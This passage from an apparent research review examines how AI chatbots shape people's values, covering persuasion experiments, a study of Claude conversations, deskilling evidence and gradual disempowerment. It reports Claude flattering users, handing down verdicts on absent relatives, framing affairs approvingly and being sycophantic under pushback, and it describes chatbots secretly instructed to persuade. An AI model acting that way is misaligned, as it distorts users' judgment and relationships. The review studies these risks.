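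Warnings work better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or others can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that the information chatbots give may be one-sided. The warning cut the effect of a persuasive political conversation by about half. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

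The contrast may arise because a person in a conversation can see the argument as someone else's and resist it, while a person who accepts a suggested phrase has written it herself. Psychologists have long known that stating a view can make people more inclined to hold it. This explanation is only a guess, since the studies also differed in other ways. If it is right, warnings would do little to protect someone who drafts her thoughts about ethics with an assistant's help.

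### Persuasion in ordinary use

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to normal life. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted into the conversation.

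The secret campaign had very little effect, moving opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's opinions differ from one another). Another group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the single conversation by 21.

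The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the secret group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features to steer users toward economic topics. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, since the estimated effect on people who did receive the message was still only about 0.07. A passing remark is much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject. Users also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

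The result is good evidence that a company could not easily change public opinion on one issue with a hidden instruction. It is less reassuring about moral advice, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to put her father in a nursing home has raised the subject herself and wants a full answer. Her situation is closer to the single long conversation than to the passing remark.

### How long do the changes last?

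The best-known evidence for a lasting effect concerns conspiracy theories. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people talk with ChatGPT about a conspiracy theory they believed. According to Landes and colleagues, belief fell by 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. A later experiment by Costello and others, cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, found that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

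Changes in opinion on other subjects have faded more. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favored it, then measured the effect again after three weeks. Both large British projects also contacted participants again.

| Experiment | Subject | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | About 60% |
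| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | UK politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | No significant loss |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | UK politics | 5–10 months | About 14% |

In the longest follow-up, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So AI's influence faded as human influence does, though it started higher. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may be an exception because those beliefs depend on factual claims, and someone who has learned that a claim is false has less reason to return to it. But someone whose opinion on housing policy has shifted will keep hearing the arguments for her old view.

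### From opinions to values

People can change their opinions without changing their values. Someone might come to support denser housing because a chatbot told her that it lowers rents, while caring about poor tenants as much as before. Much of the political persuasion in these experiments could be like this, especially since lists of factual claims worked so well. If the chatbot was wrong about rents, that is bad, but a false belief is easier to correct than a corrupted value.

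Teng and colleagues did ask moral questions, but about particular acts. They also asked how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and on their overall measure the chatbot's influence on those answers had disappeared after two weeks. They suggest this is because they had instructed the chatbot to target judgments of immorality, not punishment. But someone who had come to care less about favoritism would probably also want to punish it less. A better test would be to have the chatbot discuss the manager who promotes his relative, then ask participants about a judge who takes on a friend's criminal case. If their view of the judge also changed, and the change lasted, that would suggest the conversation had affected something more general than one rating.

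People also show what they value by what they are willing to give up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI fundraiser raised the average donation by 21 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect. This result doesn't support the idea that one conversation made people lastingly more charitable, though with such a tiny sum, it is weak evidence about larger sacrifices.

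The effects of repeated conversations might add up, but existing studies often measure attitudes right after a single exposure. *Talk2AI* (2026) responds to this limitation with a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with an AI over four weeks. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the subject went on to have about 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for those with the fewest openings, and they were no more persuaded. But these numbers are far too small to represent years of regular advice.

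During the interim, an assistant might also influence users in a way these experiments did not test, by leaning the same way on thousands of questions. For example, it might always give a little more weight to personal freedom than to duty. No single answer would have to be very persuasive, and users might keep encountering the same tendency as the effect of earlier answers wore off. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad political slant would give outside auditors more chances to spot it. That would help if the auditors agreed on what a neutral answer looks like, but neutrality is harder to define for questions about freedom and duty than when checking for a hidden instruction about basic income.

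## How often do people hand value judgments to AI?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often people ask AI what is right or what they should do. They studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. Experiments can show how a persuasive chatbot affects people's opinions, but not how often people ask it such questions.

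### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the land is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. It might leave her factual beliefs alone but pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking economic needs should override environmental protection. Or she might still value the forest but, short of time, let the assistant draft a public comment that doesn't express her view.

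They use "values" to mean lasting principles that each person has to discover for herself. So even wise and well-meant moral advice from an AI is a risk if the AI's judgment replaces her own.

The definition concerns what happens to someone in a particular situation. It is narrower than gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses influence over its institutions. It also doesn't require any loss of ability. The woman who sent the wrong comment, for example, could still have written a good one. Deskilling counts only when people needed the lost skill to see, judge or act well. The study is therefore closer to the case of the man whose assistant changed how he saw his family than to the case of the councillor who could no longer apply her own principle.

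### Potential for harm

A transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor, who could disempower a patient by controlling access to medicines and knowing more than she does. Whether that happens depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers best for her. Similarly, a conversation in which someone repeatedly asks Claude to settle moral questions counts as potential disempowerment, even if they would have reached the same answers alone.

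A small model first removed conversations of little relevance, such as coding help, and those where users had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each one from none to severe on its potential for reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion.

In a mild case under the instructions for value judgments, a user asks once whether it was rude to stop replying to someone after three dates and gets a firm yes. In a moderate case, a user asks repeatedly over eight messages whether she was selfish in a family conflict about her sister's wedding. In a severe case, a user asks for verdicts on her divorce, parenting, career and politics, and says she trusts the AI's judgment more than her own.

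The instructions exclude several things from value judgment distortion:

- moral learning, where the user works through the reasons and reaches her own position
- practice for a difficult conversation
- reassurance in a crisis, such as telling someone who has just discovered an affair that she wasn't stupid to miss it
- agreement with a value judgment the user has already made, unless Claude adds verdicts of its own
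- help with a goal the user has already chosen
- factual questions, including questions about what another person feels, which count as reality distortion if Claude answers too confidently

Excluding moral learning makes sense, but excluding agreement is more questionable. Someone who calls her brother selfish and hears for an hour that her view is reasonable may end up judging him more harshly.

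### How common it was

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates, as shares of all conversations.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, then at these rates about 48,000 a day would have severe potential for value judgment distortion, and about 525,000 would have moderate or severe potential. Claude's rates may not apply to another chatbot, since products differ in both their behavior and their users.

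The cases were concentrated in personal subjects. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 6.2% of those about society and culture, and 5.6% of those about health. The rate was close to zero in conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of the total.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for four "amplifying factors", conditions they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 in 330 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. The more severe the factor, the more often the conversation also had potential for disempowerment.

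All these figures are rough. On a test set of 50 conversations, Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable for a four-level scale, but a test this small can't detect rare errors, which matter a lot when counting something rare. If the model wrongly rated just 1 in 4,200 conversations as severe for value judgments, half of the severe cases in that row would be mistakes. Known errors include flagging conversations as treating Claude as an authority when the user was playing the master and Claude the servant. In a test, the initial filter made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

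### What people asked for

The researchers had a model group these conversations and summarize them, so they could learn what happened without reading them. In the conversations involving value judgments, Claude often judged people who weren't there. It called partners, relatives and colleagues "toxic" or "narcissistic", divided blame by percentage and told users whom to leave or block. In one group of conversations, users were having affairs, and Claude described their spouses as "emotionally dead" and the affair as "choosing authenticity". Nearly all users in the value judgment cases had asked for a verdict, and few disputed it.

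In the action distortion cases, Claude most often wrote complete scripts. For some users, it wrote nearly every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending. They sent each message with little or no change, then came back and asked for the next one.

Anthropic describes users as voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude goes along with it, so most of this doesn't look like manipulation. It is closer to Dai's worry about a person's own obedient AI than to his worry about hostile persuaders.

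The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of reality distortion in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of action distortion in about 1 in 5,600. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

The study found no actual case of value judgment distortion, but its method would miss most cases. It could detect a case only if the user noticed the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might see nothing to regret. The study also doesn't follow people across conversations, so it can't show whether any change in their values lasted.

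### A rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

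Several things could explain the rise. Users discussed personal subjects more often, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time the increase began, but the rise took several months. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have submitted ratings to complain about basic failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones even if nobody's habits had changed. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered most.

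### Approval now and regret later

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Sharma and colleagues also report low ratings for actual value judgment distortion, but they had no confirmed example to check that classifier against.

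This resembles the problem in Nadia's example, where training on approval favored flattery over candor. But each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more reserved answer. Some may have been right to want a clear opinion. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a British poll, where more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family. Like the ratings, the poll measures satisfaction rather than whether the advice was good for them.

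Developers often train an assistant using a preference model, which scores the assistant's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. They don't usually train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not much change the share that were disempowering.

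So the preference model did little to prevent such answers, though it did not favor them as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest. The measurement was noisy because the model that graded the answers sometimes labelled identical advice differently when a phrase like "but you know best" was added.

### Other usage data

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the source of the sycophancy figures Willison quoted, gives a better idea of how often people ask for personal advice. Users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations. The most common subjects were health (27%) and careers (26%), followed by relationships (12%).

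It found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which people pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Sharma and colleagues treat pushback as a sign that users are keeping their own judgment, but some users who seem to be resisting the AI may be getting it to agree with them.

The figure for ChatGPT appears to be higher. About 15% of its conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to a document an OpenAI employee gave *The New York Times* (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). OpenAI has not released the document, and the two companies may define advice differently, so the gap between 6% and 15% may not mean much.

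The best independent evidence comes from *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which separates requests for a verdict from requests for help with thinking. Someone who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is requesting a verdict, while someone who asks what might make such criticism fair or unfair is requesting help with thinking. In two public collections of conversations, more than 90% of personal requests to interpret or judge something were for a verdict. When people were choosing what to do or writing something personal, only about half of their requests left the choice or the wording to the AI.

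The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because people also ask friends whether they were unreasonable and then ignore the answer. But people do seem to ask AI for verdicts more readily than they ask humans. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with a chatbot, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was a human. People who thought they were talking to an AI asked it to judge or decide in 20% of their messages, compared with 11% for those who thought they were talking to a human. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to behave differently when posing as a human, so the label may not account for the whole gap.

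Fifty-two Americans also let the researchers analyse their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages dating back as far as December 2022. When the same person made subjective personal requests over time, the odds that they handed the judgment or decision to the AI rose by about 40% a year. Comparing people with themselves avoids the problem of a changing mix of users, which makes Anthropic's trend hard to interpret. But the sample is small, and the researchers chose people who already used AI for personal matters. As a share of all messages, such requests did not clearly rise, partly because people less often asked AI to write personal messages for them.

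Most participants misjudged their own habits. When a way of handing judgment to the AI was among a participant's three most common uses, about half the time the participant had ranked it near the bottom or left it out. After seeing the analysis, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they wanted to, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Six leaned toward having AI tell them what to do, 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusions, and 24 wanted an equal balance. The wording may have influenced these answers, since few people like to believe they want to be told what to think. Still, the answers suggest that what people approve of during a conversation can differ from what they want when they see the whole pattern.

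One participant wrote that when they were under stress or facing a big decision, they tended to let AI decide, and that they went back to working things out themselves when life returned to normal. If events move fast while value questions are deferred, such normal periods might be rare.

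## Does relying on AI weaken people's ability to judge for themselves?

People who let AI make their decisions during a stressful period can go back to deciding for themselves only if they still know how. Cognitive offloading means giving a mental task to a tool, such as a shopping list or a calculator, instead of doing it oneself. It is often sensible, but it may lead to deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice.

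Reports on this subject often confuse three measures:

- how well people do a task while they have the tool
- how well they do it just after losing the tool
- what they can do without it after months or years of use

A driver who follows her GPS down the wrong road may still be good at reading maps. If the GPS then breaks, she may be lost for ten minutes because she wasn't watching where she was going, but she hasn't lost a skill. She would have lost one if, after five years of following the GPS, she could no longer find her way with a map.

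### Performance with the tool

In July 2026, news stories reported that access to AI advice had cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The figures come from five experiments with 3,132 people, described in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details too minor to appear much in online text, so that a language model would probably give a made-up answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. After the first experiment, instead of querying it live, they showed participants one of three wrong answers it had given earlier.

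*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) presents the figures together, but they come from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% in how often people said "I don't know" comes from an experiment with 310 people. The accuracy figures combine three later experiments, in which people said "I don't know" between 17% and 35% of the time without AI and 1% or 2% of the time with it. One of these three experiments also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

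Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice less often and were more accurate, but still said "I don't know" only 2% to 8% of the time with AI, compared with 21% to 41% without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because it was nearly always wrong. That seems too strong, since participants had no obvious way to know this. Someone who usually gets good answers from AI might reasonably trust it about films. The fall in accuracy is harder to excuse, because it means some people gave up answers they would have got right. Still, the experiments don't show that anyone lost an ability, and the researchers conclude that AI changed "willingness, not capacity".

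Being willing to say "I don't know" helps people defer value questions. If an assistant always has a plausible answer about the moral status of digital minds, people may settle the question sooner than they should. This could happen without anyone losing a skill, though film trivia is weak evidence that it would.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people who use AI at work how much critical thinking they did when using it, and collected 936 examples of tasks. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves. Many said they had shifted from doing the work to overseeing it, spending less effort on finding information and more on checking what the AI had found.

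The survey didn't test anyone's thinking or follow anyone over time, so it can't show that AI made people worse at thinking. Confidence in AI may lead people to think less, or people may feel confident in AI mainly on tasks that need little thought. Thinking less about something AI does well can also be a sensible way to save time.

People don't always rely on AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors, including a randomised trial of difficult diagnoses. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, but the model alone scored 92%. These doctors would have done better to defer to it more. The results may differ from those of the film experiments because the doctors had firm opinions of their own, which few people will have about the deferred questions.

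### Performance just after losing the tool

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Other participants did all the problems without AI. Everyone could skip a problem without penalty.

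| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. They therefore kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the other. The second experiment screened people with a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

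How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have differed in other ways, even though the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

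Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the session with AI caused the lower scores, but it is less clear why. People wouldn't have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes, but those without AI had just had more practice. Some of those who had used AI may have been annoyed at losing it, and nobody earned more for correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. They don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. An Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post, *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), nevertheless described it as what happens "in the long run".

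The best-known study of this kind is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in 2025. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen people from the ChatGPT and no-tool groups returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. The former ChatGPT users, now writing unaided, still seemed less engaged, which Kosmyna and colleagues called "cognitive debt".

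Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that the MIT study needed about 159 participants. The MIT researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses of the brain data, and their paper doesn't make clear how they corrected for the false positives expected from so many. Its results and discussion sections are also inconsistent about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Everyone in that session wrote about a familiar topic, so practice could have affected the results.

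Some of the findings are unsurprising, such as that people remember a sentence less well if ChatGPT wrote it. Stanković and colleagues also point out that people who used the search engine quoted their essays about as well as people with no tool, which doesn't fit the idea that more delegation means more cognitive debt. They think the differences mostly reflect how attentive people were while writing. Only one session tested former ChatGPT users without the tool, and it had 18 people, so the study provides very little evidence about lasting harm.

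### Ability after months of use

The most useful evidence on lasting effects comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that began using such a system for some patients in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before the system was introduced with the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after.

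This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find, or make clear how the later patients came to be examined without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The later group included more men, but this can't explain the drop because men have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate.

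Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they no longer had it.

| Colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
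| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors benefited while they had the system but showed no clear benefit afterwards. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and doctors who are still learning tend to improve anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in detection without AI.

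The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the system much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Sánchez concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

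Few people are likely to give up AI during the interim, so few would benefit if the loss fades after people stop using it. Most would be in a situation more like that of the Polish doctors, who used AI regularly and sometimes had to work without it.

Research on students' long-term habits has mostly been correlational. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. A student whose routine AI use was one standard deviation higher tended to score 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the desire to understand things. Students who were keen on technology and confident with computers were more prone to this pattern, and experience with AI didn't protect them.

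Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens students' thinking habits, and weaker habits lead them to use more AI. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a similar loop in companies and warns that it could spread to human decisions in general. But the students described their own habits in a single survey, which can't show whether the AI use or the weaker habits came first. Students who already dislike reflecting may use AI more.

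The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from learning something in the first place. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on a test weeks later. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million exercises that students did over ten years in adaptive learning software. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. These students never acquired the knowledge, rather than losing it, but that distinction matters less in a long interim, when most people would have grown up with AI.

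A group can also lose understanding that no single member had. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes how a researcher named Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean a programming team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its own software. The programmers might all still be skilled but unable to explain why the program works as it does. Something similar could happen to a legislature that adopted AI-drafted rules for decades. Its members might still reason well individually but no longer know what the rules were for or which objections they were meant to answer.

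### Can people lose moral skill?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued since 2013 that technology can cause moral deskilling. She starts from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that being good takes more than good intentions. A person also has to notice, for example, that a joke has humiliated a colleague, see what matters in that situation and respond well. People learn to do this through practice. As *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) summarises her view, technologies that make decisions for people or capture their attention take away opportunities to practise. Someone could therefore keep their good intentions but lose the ability to act on them.

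One reason to care about such a loss is that the AI might fail or be unavailable. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) discusses another reason, also from Vallor, which is that using some skills is part of living well. A father who had an AI write every apology to his daughter might send her better apologies, but he would be missing something valuable even if the AI never failed.

The studies of writing and diagnosis are weak evidence about moral skill. Spotting polyps is a narrow visual task that doctors do only at work, so AI can take over most of their practice at it, but people use moral judgment all day, with their families, neighbors and coworkers. A contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a collection of replies to two critics of machines that make moral decisions, argues that people will go on needing moral reasoning as long as they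 deal with other people.

This is a good reply if the worry is about ordinary decency. It is less convincing for the deferred questions, because getting along with a neighbor does little to prepare someone to decide how many people should exist. People may also get less everyday practice than the reply depends on. In the usage data, quarrels with partners and relatives are among the things people most often ask AI to judge.

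Moral judgment is also unusually hard to monitor. Norway's national registry records how often doctors find polyps, so a decline would eventually become visible. Nobody keeps a similar record of moral mistakes, and people often disagree about what counts as one. Someone whose moral judgment was getting worse might not notice, because she would be using that same judgment to assess it.

Most of the writing on moral deskilling is conceptual, according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. Researchers could test for deskilling directly by randomly assigning people to take their moral problems to an AI adviser for a year or to work through them without one. Both groups would then face unfamiliar dilemmas without AI. The researchers could score whether people noticed the relevant considerations, could answer objections and knew when they were unsure,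 rather than whether their answers were right.

### Writing, calculators and moral advice

People have worried about earlier tools too. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop practising their memory. Lee and colleagues mention similar objections to printing, calculators and the internet. The king was probably right about memory, since few people today can recite an epic poem. But writing also let people compare long arguments and build on work from centuries earlier, so it would be odd to say that it made them worse thinkers. Calculators likewise took over long division and left students more time to work out which calculation a problem needed.

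AI might also shift effort rather than reduce it, as it did for the office workers who spent less time finding information and more time checking it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Vallor to suggest that people who hand over technical tasks could put more effort into judgment and character. It also warns that people may always hand over the same kind of task first and so lose one particular skill, even if they stay capable in other ways.

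The comparison with earlier tools works best when AI does a well-defined part of a job. A calculator doesn't choose what to calculate, and a notebook doesn't draw conclusions from the notes in it. But when a woman asks an assistant whether it would be wrong to move her father into a nursing home, the assistant can do the whole job. She still has to decide whether to accept the answer, and doing that well takes much the same skill as reaching it herself. A programmer can check an AI's answer by running the code, and a doctor can check one by sending a polyp to the laboratory, but the main way to check a moral verdict is with more moral judgment.

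Lee and colleagues also cite an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in the 1980s. When a machine handles the routine cases, people are left with the exceptions but no longer get the practice that would have prepared them. Nearly all the deferred questions are exceptions, so a society that had let AI settle its ordinary disputes for decades would be out of practice when it faced them, and would be tempted to let AI answer them too.

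## What happens to shared values when AI makes and selects much of culture?

People get their values partly from arguments and advice, but also from songs, sermons, jokes, films and what their friends seem to admire. If AI comes to write much of this material and choose who sees it, a society's values could change even among people who never ask a chatbot for moral advice.

### How AI enters culture

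Researchers in cultural evolution study how ideas and habits spread through a population. They distinguish variation (new versions appear), transmission (people pass them on) and selection (some catch on and others disappear). According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Brinkmann and colleagues argue in "Machine Culture" (2023) that AI is changing all three. AI systems come up with new things, from game strategies to scientific results. Chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommender systems influence what people learn and from whom.

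Suppose a chatbot drafts a eulogy that praises a woman for her independence, where her family would once have praised her loyalty. A recommender shows a recording of it to thousands of strangers, and some of them copy its tone in eulogies for their own parents. Nobody decided that independence should matter more. *Technohybridism* (2026) similarly describes changes in language as the unplanned result of many people trying to communicate, with AI-written text now among the inputs.

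Machine inventions can last in human groups, at least in problem-solving. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment with 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations had three machines in the first generation, and the others were entirely human. The machines had a lasting effect when they found strategies that people rarely discover but can easily learn and teach. People can usually tell whether a strategy solves a problem, but they have no such test for a new way of praising the dead.

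### Culture that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over its future even if no AI system suddenly seized power. The economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they need people to run. A custom that ruined everyone who practised it would soon have nobody left to pass it on. If AI systems could compose, perform, discuss and recommend without human help, this check would weaken. Ideas could then spread because they suited AI systems or exploited human weaknesses. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises the argument as describing a practically irreversible process in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

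Well-behaved AI might not prevent this. In the online discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors says that even AI representatives fully loyal to their users might fail to solve collective action problems, in which each person acts sensibly but the group ends up worse off. For example, a songwriter might prefer a world where people write the songs but use AI anyway because her competitors do. The author is uncertain and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

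Jedlička mainly objects that the paper describes only feedback that makes things worse. Societies usually notice when a technology is changing them. They argue about it, form movements and sometimes reject it. He cites the historian Roland's idea that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. This is a good reason to doubt that societies would slide smoothly into disempowerment. It is less reassuring about deferring value questions, because Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, which would make patient reflection harder. People are also more likely to organise against losing their jobs than against a slow change in shared values, such as which qualities people praise in eulogies.

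*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. Davidson writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better and even give people more effective control. He also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. That seems plausible for unemployment or a badly run ministry, where the harm would be fairly obvious. Cultural change is harder to correct this way because people would judge the change by the values they held after it.

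### Models that learn from people who learn from models

Influence also runs from people to AI. Developers train language models on what people write and which answers they prefer. People then learn from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop strengthens beliefs people already hold, reduces the variety of views and may eventually make a false belief permanent.

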